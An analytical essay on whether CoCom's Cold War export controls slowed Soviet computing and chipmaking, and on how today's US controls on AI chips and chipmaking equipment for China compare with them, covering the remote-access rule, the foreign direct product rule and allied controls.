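Buying a factory avoided the work of reverse engineering, but the results could still be poor. A Japanese firm built a plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire memory, which stores data on magnetically coated wires. It handed the plant over in December 1976, with enough documentation to build others, and stopped making plated-wire memory itself that same year. The plant was rated to make 120 million bits a year, more than similar plants in Japan. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of its rated capacity for that period. The CIA heard that the Japanese equipment worked but the Soviet metals were not good enough.

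The Bucy Report had ranked turnkey factories first among ways to transfer technology. The Yerevan plant shows how much a factory depends on its suppliers, though it does not disprove that ranking. Soviet engineers had a similar problem when they tried to copy American oil-well pumps. They took several pumps apart but could not get the nickel and other metals that made the originals durable, because the government kept most strategic metals for defence.

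The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) found that the Soviet Union usually needed two to seven years to get imported technology working in a factory. The best figures come from Western firms that supplied the Soviet chemical industry. In a survey of 31 projects, Soviet buyers took an average of 6.7 years from the first contract inquiry to the start of production, about twice as long as Western buyers. An import order could need 18 signatures, and the officials who negotiated it often knew little about the factory that would use the equipment. Managers also had little reason to hurry, because the state charged very little interest on capital. Soviet inspectors who visited 45 petrochemical complexes in 1979 found equipment lying unprotected at 24 of them.

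The government's fear of foreign contacts caused further delays. In 1974 the Soviet Union imported IBM's Information Management System, a program for handling large databases. IBM left some information out of the manuals because it expected to send staff to help customers. Soviet officials refused the help, and the system never worked well. In the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale, by contrast, the buyers insisted on foreign training and service.

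Soviet incentives discouraged managers from using new technology even when it worked. Planners judged a factory mainly by whether it met its monthly output target. A manager who introduced a new chip had to stop or slow the production line, which put the staff's bonuses at risk. If the change succeeded, planners could raise the target. A machine-tool plant in Ivanovo, which Soviet leaders later praised as a model innovator, lost two million roubles in incentive funds and half its staff when it modernised largely on its own initiative in the 1970s.

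Customers had little power to demand better. A factory's responsibility for a computer ended when it left the building, so buyers often waited a long time for repairs and designers seldom heard what had gone wrong. Excessive secrecy led institutes to duplicate each other's work without knowing it. Institutes sometimes designed products that the assigned factory could not make, and these had to be redesigned. By the 1980s, factories under 30 ministries were making parts for personal computers, and buyers complained that hardware and software were not standardised.

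These explanations fit what happened to Ryad and the SM series, but much of the CIA's most detailed evidence comes from chemicals and other civilian industries. Delays in those industries, like the troubles of the Volga car plant, are limited evidence about military electronics, which had a higher priority.

### The case for copying

A good copy of an old chip could be enough for the Soviet armed forces. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet weapons had used copies of Texas Instruments chips since the mid-1970s, with important improvements in quality. Soviet designers also put new chips into weapons while the factories were still making prototypes, whereas American designers usually waited for full production, and this made up for some of the delay in copying. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few,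 and that shortages mainly affected everyone else.

Soviet engineers could also compensate for unreliable parts. They put three computers in each intercontinental missile so that it could survive the failure of one. If each computer has a 5 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.7 percent. Individual computers failed during test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of the computer system as a whole. Redundancy helped less with missile defence and large command systems, which needed more speed than Soviet computers could provide.

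Importing technology also saved time, despite the delays. Soviet chemical plants took an average of 15 years to develop a technology themselves and bring it to normal production, according to a separate Soviet survey. That is more than twice the figure for imports, although the surveys measured slightly different things. But the CIA thought a technology might spread through the economy faster if Soviet engineers had developed it themselves. Engineers could learn from an imported machine what its designers had done, but not how to design the next one.

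The Soviet Union also lost some of its own designers by copying. Cappiello writes that a number of computer researchers left the field as money for independent projects dried up. But in the 1970s Soviet teams still developed computers of their own, such as the M-10, a fast scientific machine, and the Elbrus-1, which borrowed ideas from the American company Burroughs but was much more ambitious. The Elbrus-1 could in theory have up to ten processors, but almost all the machines known to one CIA source had only one, and slow disk drives limited what they could do. Its designers had avoided copying IBM, but they depended on the same industry for parts as the makers of Ryad.

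This weakens Dijkstra's verdict. A computer family designed in the bloc would have needed the same chips, disks and programmers as Ryad, and the bloc would have had to write all the software itself. Amdahl, Hitachi and Fujitsu also followed IBM's architecture and competed with IBM successfully, but they had access to modern chips. By 1984 their computers used matrix chips, which makers can adapt to different tasks by changing the wiring between standard components. According to Przhijalkovskiy, Soviet factories did not mass-produce such chips until the third generation of Ryad was ending.

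## How much of the Soviet lag did the controls cause?

In the mid-1980s, Western experts generally put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind in computers and related technology. Nobody has measured how much of that lag came from CoCom's controls. Most later writers give more weight to the Soviet economy, which was bad at using new technology, no matter how engineers had obtained it. But the controls probably added to the lag in chipmaking, where Soviet factories most needed help from Western firms.

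### What counts as success

Whether CoCom worked depends on its goal. If the goal was to deny the Soviet Union a capability, a few leaks could make the controls fail. If it was to stay some years ahead, leaks mattered only when they helped Soviet engineers advance faster than the West did. Controls that only made technology more expensive could also be worthwhile, because they left the Soviet Union with less to spend on other things.

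The controls did a poor job of keeping Western technology from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials estimated that about 70 percent of what they acquired in the West in the late 1970s was under export controls, according to *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies study. The share was much the same in the early 1980s, when the controls were stricter. The study's panel thought a complete embargo was possible only for very expensive items that existed in small numbers, such as supercomputers. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno write that CoCom clearly failed if it was meant to stop the Soviet Union from being a military equal.

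Many officials had a more modest aim. The State Department's 1950 memorandum had already called trade controls a delaying tactic. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) describes the later aim as preserving "lead time", an advantage of some years in critical fields. To judge the controls by that aim, we need to know how long the lead was and how much shorter it would have been without them.

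### Estimates of the lead

The main estimates of the Western lead do not agree:

| Who made the estimate | Period | Technology | Western lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain | 1978 | Electronics | About 2 to 5 years |
| US Defense Department | Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10 to 12 years |
| US Defense Department | Mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 years |
| Experts at a CIA conference | 1986 | Microelectronics | About 5 years |
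| Experts at a CIA conference | 1986 | Information technology generally | 5 to 10 years or more |
| National Academies panel | 1987 | Most dual-use technology | About 5 to 10 years |

Mountain had directed the Defense Department's work on export controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports his estimate that controls on electronics "contributed to" a lead of two to five years. The range covers the whole lead, not just the part the controls caused.

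The Defense Department based its figures on the Farewell documents and blamed Soviet acquisitions for the shrinking lead. If the lead fell from 11 years to five in a decade, Soviet engineers made 16 years' worth of Western progress in ten years. That is hard to believe, because Soviet factories were still struggling to make 64-kilobit memory chips in 1987. The department's starting figure of 11 years is also at least twice Mountain's, although he made his estimate only a few years later.

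The experts may have disagreed partly because they were measuring different things. The Soviet lag was much shorter for the first samples of a new memory chip than for mass production. The lag in using the technology was longer still, according to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), which records the conclusions of the 1986 conference.

A five-year Western lead in chips did not produce an equal lead in military equipment. The National Academies panel found that equipment in service with the Soviet armed forces was often as modern as the West's. The Soviet Union gave weapons priority, while Western weapons often contained older technology than what was on sale in Western shops.

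The people who made these estimates also had different interests. Mountain was judging a programme he had run, and the Defense Department was campaigning for stricter controls. The panel and the conference had less at stake, and they roughly agreed with each other. The panel thought the Soviet Union was not closing the gap in most dual-use technology, which is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department's account of microelectronics unless chips were an exception.

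### The missing comparison

All these figures describe the total lag. The effect of the controls is the difference between that lag and the one the Soviet Union would have had without them:

*effect of the controls = actual lag − lag without controls*

The controls caused only the part of the lag that would not have existed without them, which could be none of it. For example, if the Soviet Union was seven years behind and would have been five years behind anyway, the controls caused two years of the lag. Nobody could observe a Soviet Union that traded freely with the West, so historians have to look for imperfect comparisons.

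Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet imports of Western technology in detail, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay progress. He did not estimate how many years of delay it caused. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls his study authoritative.

One possible test is what happened when the controls changed. Levin and colleagues point out that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, yet the Soviet Union did not catch up in between. They also write that studies of the controls found no substantial evidence of a large effect on Soviet technology.

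This test is less decisive than it looks. The looser rules did not cover the technology for making computers. Soviet factories were also slow to get imported technology working, so purchases made in the mid-1970s might not have shown results until around 1980. Western companies kept improving their products during this time, so the Soviet Union could have gained from the looser rules and still ended the decade as far behind as it began.

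### What the Soviet Union could have had and did not use

Another approach is to look at technology that the controls did not keep out. If the Soviet Union lagged there too, something else must have held it back. In *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), the computer scientist Seymour Goodman found a good deal of evidence of such lags.

Soviet engineers had a working stored-program computer in 1951, two years after the first British one. The American lead became overwhelming only in the following years. By the mid-1960s, every industrial country outside the communist world had accepted that lead and was working closely with American firms. The Soviet Union instead restricted travel by its own specialists, made little use of joint ventures, and got less than it could have from the Western technology it did obtain.

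The Soviet Union also put less effort into digital computers. Soviet planners long favoured analogue machines, which represent numbers by voltages or currents and suited engineering calculations. They saw little need for the office work that was creating a mass market for digital computers in America. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistorised successor, the M-220, in about 15 years, while IBM made more than 14,000 computers in its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. The M-220 did not appear until late 1964, although knowledge of transistors had spread quickly through the West. Goodman thought that the Soviet armed forces could have had better machines sooner if they had pressed for them.

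Software is an even better test, because the West couldn't effectively withhold it. IBM's programs were running at thousands of sites around the world. Several East European countries had legally bought IBM 360 computers, with the software and the right to join SHARE, the main IBM users' group. Goodman argued that a serious attempt to deny the bloc this software would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union. Yet the experts at the CIA conference regarded application software as the greatest Soviet weakness.

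The controls may still have had an indirect effect on software. Until the early 1970s most Soviet computers had too little memory to run the programs that translate ordinary programming languages, so programmers had to write in machine code. Better hardware would have let more people write software and share it. But by 1979 Soviet factories were making more computers than they could support, and importing more machines would not have solved that problem.

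Like the Soviet Union, East Germany and Hungary had planned economies and faced CoCom controls, but Goodman thought that some East European countries might be ahead of the Soviet Union in computing for their size. He suggested that their closer contact with Western specialists was one of the main reasons. This is evidence that isolation harmed Soviet computing, but the Soviet government was itself responsible for much of that isolation.

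The controls may themselves have contributed to Soviet isolation. Goodman attributes the isolation partly to a wish for an independent capability in a strategic technology, and an embargo gave the Soviet Union a reason to want one. Cappiello argues that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet policy, and that the two sides' policies together widened the gap far more than anyone expected.

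Goodman's later chapter, *The Impact of U.S. Export Controls on the Soviet Computer Industry*, examines five technologies separately: large scientific computers, magnetic disks, chips, magnetic-core memory and software. This is better than looking for one figure for the whole industry, because the West could withhold a supercomputer or a disk factory much more easily than a program.

### The chemical industry

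The Soviet chemical industry had easier access to Western equipment than the computer industry did. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Hanson found that the first wave of this equipment left the chemical industry dependent on more of it. If controls had been the main cause of Soviet backwardness, chemical plants should have learned from their imports and gradually needed fewer of them.

Soviet managers were reluctant to run the equipment on their own judgement. At one plant, they made the British suppliers expand an instruction to open a valve, adding that the operator should use both hands and turn it three times anticlockwise. Managers who wanted this much guidance were unlikely to adapt the plant or design a better one.

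Imports saved the industry years of development, but they did not enable it to build the next generation of plants itself. The same could have happened in electronics without controls. The Soviet Union would have had newer chip factories, but would probably have had to keep buying replacements.

We cannot infer from the comparison how long the lag in chips would have been without the embargo. Chemical processes generally change more slowly than chips, so a chemical plant that starts production several years late may still be useful, whereas a chip line that late may be two generations out of date. The Soviet armed forces also cared more about chips and could direct better engineers to them. The chemical industry shows that a planned economy could stay dependent without an embargo, but the embargo on chipmaking equipment may still have had an effect.

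### Did CoCom work?

In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Oskar Galeev and Sastry write of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". They argue that it reinforced America's early lead because it was already in place when transistors transformed telecommunications. They also stress how little access the Soviet Union had to American engineers.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it needed and was "thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". The historian Chris Miller blames the Soviet strategy of copying, which he says "condemned them to backwardness".

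The two sides are closer than these statements suggest. Galeev and Sastry also describe CoCom's results as possibly mixed, and they say the critical Soviet problem was distributing technology after it arrived. They found that a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic committee might all compete for the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls "plausibly contributed" to the Western lead when the allies coordinated them well.

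They disagree mainly about what the outcome proves. The West kept its lead while CoCom existed, as we would expect if the controls worked, but also if the Soviet economy was incapable of catching up. The evidence from software and chemicals favours Lind and Mastanduno, because the Soviet Union did badly even where the controls were weak. That evidence is less useful for chipmaking, where Soviet buyers went without most of the teaching that a willing Western partner could have provided.

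### Did the controls and the economy reinforce each other?

Controls could matter less when the target country's economy is weak. Suppose the West develops ten useful manufacturing methods in a year and the controls keep out five. A country that can use 80 percent of the methods it obtains loses four, using four instead of eight. A country that can use only 20 percent loses one. Levin and colleagues reason this way when they argue that restricting imports will not change the rate of innovation in an economy that cannot exploit them.

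But a weak economy also has fewer ways to replace what the controls keep out. If a capable country cannot buy a lithography tool, its own firms may develop one. The experts at the CIA conference thought the Soviet Union would fall far short of its targets if it had to rely on its own resources. They saw the economic system as the main obstacle, because it did not reward people for developing or applying new technology. Yet they thought the greatest Soviet needs, in microelectronics, software and the design of large systems, were extremely hard to meet through imports without active Western help, which export controls limited. They believed the country could skip a generation in fields such as microelectronics only with major help from a country like Japan.

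Poor incentives and CoCom's controls could have worked together to cause the lag. Poor incentives left Soviet industry dependent on foreign technology. The controls made it harder to get that technology with training and support, so engineers relied more on samples and smuggled machines, from which they learned less. The National Academies panel thought that dependence on generally outdated Western equipment might have widened the lag, especially in computer science.

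Western help did not guarantee success, as the Japanese-built memory plant in Yerevan had shown when it failed. The controls probably added some years to the lag in making advanced chips and less to the lag in software. Any more precise estimate would be a guess. If the Soviet economy had been better at using technology, the controls might have delayed it more at first, but it would also have been better able to develop substitutes.

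### What the controls cost the Soviet Union

There is better evidence that the controls raised Soviet costs, although nobody has convincingly estimated the total. Smugglers charged heavily for their risks, as Bruchhausen's network apparently did for its chip testers. Competition between Soviet agencies for the same machines probably pushed prices up further, and CoCom was only partly responsible for that.

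The best-known figures estimate what the Soviet Union gained and the West lost when technology got through, but to calculate the benefit of the controls, we would need to know how much more would have got through without them. According to Soviet documents, two arms-making ministries saved the equivalent of $800 million in research costs between 1976 and 1980 by using Western technology. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisitions cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. The National Academies panel and the experts it consulted found the methods and conclusions of the Pentagon's 1985 study of these gains and losses unconvincing.

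### What the controls cost Western exporters

The figure of $9.3 billion for the cost to the American economy in 1985 comes from William Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, a study for the same panel. He added up six items:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to communist countries | 1.4 |
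| Companies' administrative costs | 0.5 |
| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Sales for which the government refused a licence | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |

An estimated 97 percent of the foreign sales that needed a licence were to Western buyers, who could often avoid the delay and paperwork by choosing a non-American supplier. American companies therefore lost about four times as many sales in the West as in the communist countries.

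Finan's estimate of lost sales to Western countries rests on one industry, analytical instruments. The United States had loosened and then tightened its interpretation of the shared rules for these products, so he could compare exports under the two policies. The stricter policy appeared to reduce exports by 7 to 12 percent. He took 10 percent as the loss on individually licensed sales to CoCom countries other than Canada and adjusted it for other Western destinations. He assumed half the individual-licence rate for sales under bulk licences and one-tenth of the individual-licence rate for sales that needed no application. He based the last two rates largely on his own judgement and described the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

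He assumed that American firms would have won about a tenth of a $14.4 billion market in communist countries. He then multiplied the total lost exports of $7.3 billion by 25,800 jobs per billion dollars to get a loss of 188,000 jobs.

Finan considered $9.3 billion conservative because it left out long-term damage and sales by foreign firms that used American parts. But it may be too high. It adds research spending and profits to lost sales, although both come out of sales revenue, so it partly counts the same money twice. A more basic objection, from the Congressional Research Service (2000), is that workers and factories that lose an export order can usually make something else, so the loss to the whole economy is normally only a fraction of the lost sales. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* wrongly described the whole $9.3 billion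 as lost sales. It also reported that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, had denounced the panel's study and its authors.

Most of the cost Finan estimated came from American rules that were stricter or slower than the allies'. If every CoCom member had applied the same rules in the same way, American firms would have had little or no disadvantage against their Western competitors. The estimate therefore supports aligning American practice with the allies' more than it supports abolishing CoCom. The panel still supported controls that the allies developed and applied together.

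The losses were also greatest for the goods whose control did least for security. Finan estimated that 94 percent of licensed sales were of goods with low or medium military importance. Foreign companies could often supply these, but the most sensitive goods had few suppliers outside the United States.

Lost sales could eventually reduce the American lead as well, because companies would have less to spend on research. Finan estimated that industrial research spending in the five high-technology sectors he studied would fall by 1 to 2 percent. If technical progress slowed in proportion, ten years of controls would have set those sectors back about five to ten weeks, a small loss compared with a lead of several years. But his estimate covers only short-run losses. The Los Angeles Times reported that the panel had repeatedly heard in Europe that companies were switching to suppliers outside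 the United States, and American firms could not count on winning those customers back.

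## How closely do today's AI hardware controls resemble CoCom?

Under CoCom, American firms lost most from rules that their own government applied and its allies did not. The controls on AI hardware that the United States has imposed on China since 2022 depend even more on such rules. As with CoCom, the aim is to stay ahead of a rival in technology with military uses, and most of the important suppliers are American or allied. But today's controls have no equivalent committee, and the United States writes the rules itself, applies many of them directly to foreign companies, and bargains with each ally separately.

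### The controls from 2022 to 2024

In August 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of the most powerful chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, according to Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). In October it issued broader controls on advanced chips, the software for designing them and the machines for making them. The Biden administration called this approach a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few militarily important technologies and open trade in everything else.

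The US government expanded its controls in October 2023. Nvidia had begun selling China the A800 and H800, less advanced versions of its banned chips, so the government changed the performance limits. It also required licences for sales to 43 more countries, because Chinese firms could buy through foreign subsidiaries, and controlled several dozen more technologies and materials used in chipmaking.

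In December 2024 it added 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. A processor with too little HBM spends much of its time waiting for data. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the analyst Gregory Allen, who points out that Chinese firms could still buy HBM in massive volumes before the December controls.

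In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

### The reversals on the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the limits on sales to China. In spring 2025 the Trump administration restricted it anyway, along with American chip-design software. By August the administration had allowed sales of both again, reportedly because China had agreed to relax its own controls on critical minerals.

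In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a Texas National Security Review interview with Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, Mastanduno says allies disliked this because Washington had told them what to restrict and then made a side deal with China, perhaps for commercial advantage. CoCom's members complained similarly when President Carter blocked a computer sale over the trials of Soviet dissidents. In both cases the United States used a shared security policy for a purpose its partners had not agreed to.

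The H200 is more powerful than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China is not allowed to buy. The US government now considers H200 sales to China case by case. Records released by a House committee show that American chipmakers have won approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 less advanced chips, including H200s and a comparable chip from AMD. The Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to the Chinese armed forces. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences, so China has received fewer chips than were approved.

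These approvals resemble CoCom's exceptions, but no ally has a vote on whether Nvidia may sell to China.

### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies could legally use chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. In 2009 the Commerce Department decided that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips and rent them remotely to a customer in China.

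A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed much of this gap. Under the rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the chips' owner starts serving such customers later. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

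"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold equals about 760 H200s. The same government has approved direct sales to China of more than a thousand times as many chips, although not all of them are H200s.

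This rule is better designed than the MTOPS limits of the 1990s, which did not count computers that users joined through an ordinary network. The new rule counts all the chips in a data centre together, and those in separate data centres if they share work as one system. But a Chinese company might still rent from several unconnected data centres, each below the threshold. The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter knows about its customer, as it did when Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian weapons laboratory.

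Besides the data-centre rule, the government now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. American-owned buyers there are exempt, subject to reporting. *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the government restricted shipments to seven Southeast Asian companies the same month. The government also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

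The Commerce Department issued the data-centre rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). American agencies also argued over computer exports in CoCom's time, but what they agreed on was only the American position for the meeting in Paris. Their agreement now produces a rule that binds companies around the world.

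### Three bills in Congress

A president can loosen a regulation quickly, as the H20 episode showed, so some members of Congress want to write the controls into law. In early December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes what they would do:

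- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

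The 30-day review resembles the one CoCom gave its members for mid-range computers, but American legislators would do the reviewing instead of allied governments. The 150-day period would let allies act first, but on a policy Congress had already chosen.

As in the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair, a scandal has helped supporters of stricter controls. Lawmakers said allegations about the personal ties of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made new laws more likely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). But in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). His position is compatible with a ban on Blackwell chips, but Congress could use the 30-day review to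 block sales of older chips that the administration wants to allow.

### The foreign direct product rule

Other countries make most of the world's advanced chips, so US controls would be weak if they covered only goods exported from the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology or tools. The rule dates from 1959, but the United States has greatly widened it for chips.

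Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI processor and orders it from a manufacturer in Taiwan:

1. The manufacturer has to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre processor. The same presumption applies to the companies that package chips. In November 2026 the United States narrowed the ways to rebut it.
2. The manufacturer considers how it will make the chip. If it uses American software or equipment, the finished chip can fall under American law even if it has no American parts and never enters the United States.
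3. The manufacturer then needs an American licence to deliver the chip to China.
4. If it delivers the chip without one, the United States can penalise it. A chipmaker that lost access to American equipment would find it very hard to keep working.

The second step applies to nearly every chipmaker. Emily Kilcrease, an expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, says that virtually no chip can be made without some American tools or design software.

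A related rule normally exempts a foreign product from US controls if American parts make up only a small share of its value. In October 2023 the United States cut that share to zero for advanced lithography equipment. It tightened the rules further in December 2024, and the Rhodium Group, a research firm, concluded that a single American chip in a foreign plant or its main equipment could be enough to bring the plant's products under US control.

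CoCom needed its members' consent because each government licensed its own exporters. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington restrict foreign exporters directly, and allied governments cannot veto new restrictions. President Reagan tried something similar with his pipeline sanctions, but lifted them within months after allied governments defied him. Today's chipmakers would find it harder to defy Washington because they need American equipment every day and cannot easily replace it.

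The rule still gives foreign firms a strong reason to find replacements. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where strict American controls encouraged foreign makers to design satellites without American parts. The American share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. The controls may not explain the whole fall, because the industry changed in other ways over those years. Chipmakers would also find the switch harder, since they would have to replace machines at many stages of production, while a satellite maker needs only a different part.

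### What the allies control themselves

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. Since September 2023 the government has also required export licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older technology. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limit their exports only "under significant duress". When the US government complained that ASML was still filling Chinese orders for DUV machines, the Dutch government said it would not get involved.

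Japan has required licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. It avoids naming China as the target, much as CoCom's members avoided publicity. It also resisted a US request to add chipmaking chemicals.

South Korea had no chip controls of its own aimed at China when Lind and Mastanduno wrote in 2025. South Korean companies sold China fewer advanced chips because they had to comply with American rules. The HBM control therefore depends heavily on the foreign direct product rule, because two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's HBM.

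Taiwan's government added Huawei and SMIC, two of China's most important chip companies, to its list of restricted customers in June 2025. But American rules do more to determine which AI chips TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, can make for Chinese customers.

Washington has also made exceptions to keep these partners on its side. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all have factories in China, and the Biden administration let them send restricted technology there if it was below the most advanced level. CoCom's members made the same kind of bargain when they let Britain sell its slower computers to the East.

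### Conditions then and now

The table compares the two sets of controls on the conditions that mattered most in CoCom's history.

| Condition | CoCom and the Soviet Union | Today's controls and China |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Mostly members, but several could often supply the same item, and some neutral countries could too | The United States and a few partners, with a single supplier at some stages |
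| Shared threat | Nearly all members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union | Some suppliers face no direct threat from China |
| Trade with the target | At most 10 percent of members' trade | China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Retaliation | Little power to retaliate in high technology | China supplies most of several critical minerals |
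| Use of technology | Poor outside military projects | Strong in many civilian industries |
| Institution | Weekly committee with a common list and vetoes | Separate national rules and bilateral deals |

Lind and Mastanduno accept that the concentration of suppliers favours today's controls, as it did CoCom's, but they argue that nearly every other condition is less favourable now than it was then.

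They point out that CoCom's members shared a threat, and that repeated crises over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East reminded them they might have to fight the Soviet Union. Today, only Japan comes close to the American view of China. South Korea and Taiwan are near China but wary of provoking it, and they worry about being drawn into a war between China and the United States. European governments worry about China largely because it supports Russia.

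Export controls cost countries more when they trade more with the target. Some European governments fought for sales to the East even though these were a small part of their trade. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, and the chairman of SK Hynix has said his company could not recover from losing the Chinese market. Nvidia, by contrast, has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The next round of controls on equipment would therefore hurt Dutch and Japanese firms more than Nvidia.

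The lack of a committee also causes delays. A CoCom decision applied to all members at once, but Washington has announced restrictions before its partners adopted their own, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile equipment. On the other hand, Washington can now act without waiting for other governments, while CoCom's unanimity rule let a single member hold up a new restriction.

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, two export control specialists, have proposed a successor, "CoCom's daughter", to coordinate controls on China, Russia and other authoritarian states. Lind and Mastanduno oppose it because they think a formal body would force governments to choose publicly between the United States and China. They think a country such as South Korea might refuse to join, and Washington would then have to decide whether to punish an ally. CoCom partly avoided that problem by having no treaty and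 keeping its lists secret. Secrecy would be much harder now because the United States publishes detailed rules and names the Chinese companies it restricts.

### How China can retaliate

The Soviet Union could refuse to buy Western goods, but it had little that Western technology companies needed. China supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and it has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. It has also warned South Korean firms that they would lose their supplies of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, if they supplied American military contractors with equipment containing them. That resembles an American re-export control, since China was trying to restrict where goods could go after leaving the country.

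China can also penalise individual companies and withhold approval for mergers. In Germany, fear of retaliation has been the main argument against a tougher line. Beijing has also denounced the three bills in Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

If the reports of a deal are right, the H20 reversal is the best evidence that this pressure works, because China used its chokepoint in minerals to loosen an American chokepoint in chips. But China's chokepoint, like the American one, could weaken with use. The pipe embargo of 1962 encouraged the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe, and a long mineral embargo would likewise encourage other countries to open mines and refineries.

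### China's ability to use what it gets

China is much better than the Soviet Union was at learning from foreign technology. For decades it required foreign investors to share technology with Chinese firms, which then had to compete for customers, unlike Soviet factories. Lind and Mastanduno cite solar cells, where China now has about 80 percent of world exports, and lithium-ion batteries, where it has about 80 percent of world supply. They conclude that China can adapt to controls in ways the Soviet Union could not.

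These industries are imperfect guides to chipmaking. China could get help from foreign researchers and investors in learning to make solar panels, but the United States and its partners are trying to withhold such help with advanced chips. A capable economy may also lose more at first when it cannot buy a machine, because it would have made better use of it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* itself says chokepoint controls work best in the short term, before the target has had time to adapt. China's abilities are therefore a stronger argument against relying on the controls for decades than against using them to gain a few years.

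### Why controls could be easier now

Supporters of the controls can answer that CoCom rarely had chokepoints as narrow as today's. When Carter stopped Sperry Univac from selling the Soviet news agency a computer system, a French group supplied one. A Chinese firm that cannot get an EUV machine from ASML has no other supplier. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue more generally that the United States gains great power from its central position in such supply networks. The supporters' answer is strongest for the most advanced equipment. China already has many older DUV machines, which can still make useful AI chips, though the chips cost more to make and more of them are faulty.

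Controls can also affect equipment after its sale. A modern lithography machine comes with maintenance and software updates, so a government can make it less useful by barring the manufacturer's engineers from servicing it. CoCom's members could seldom do this with smuggled equipment.

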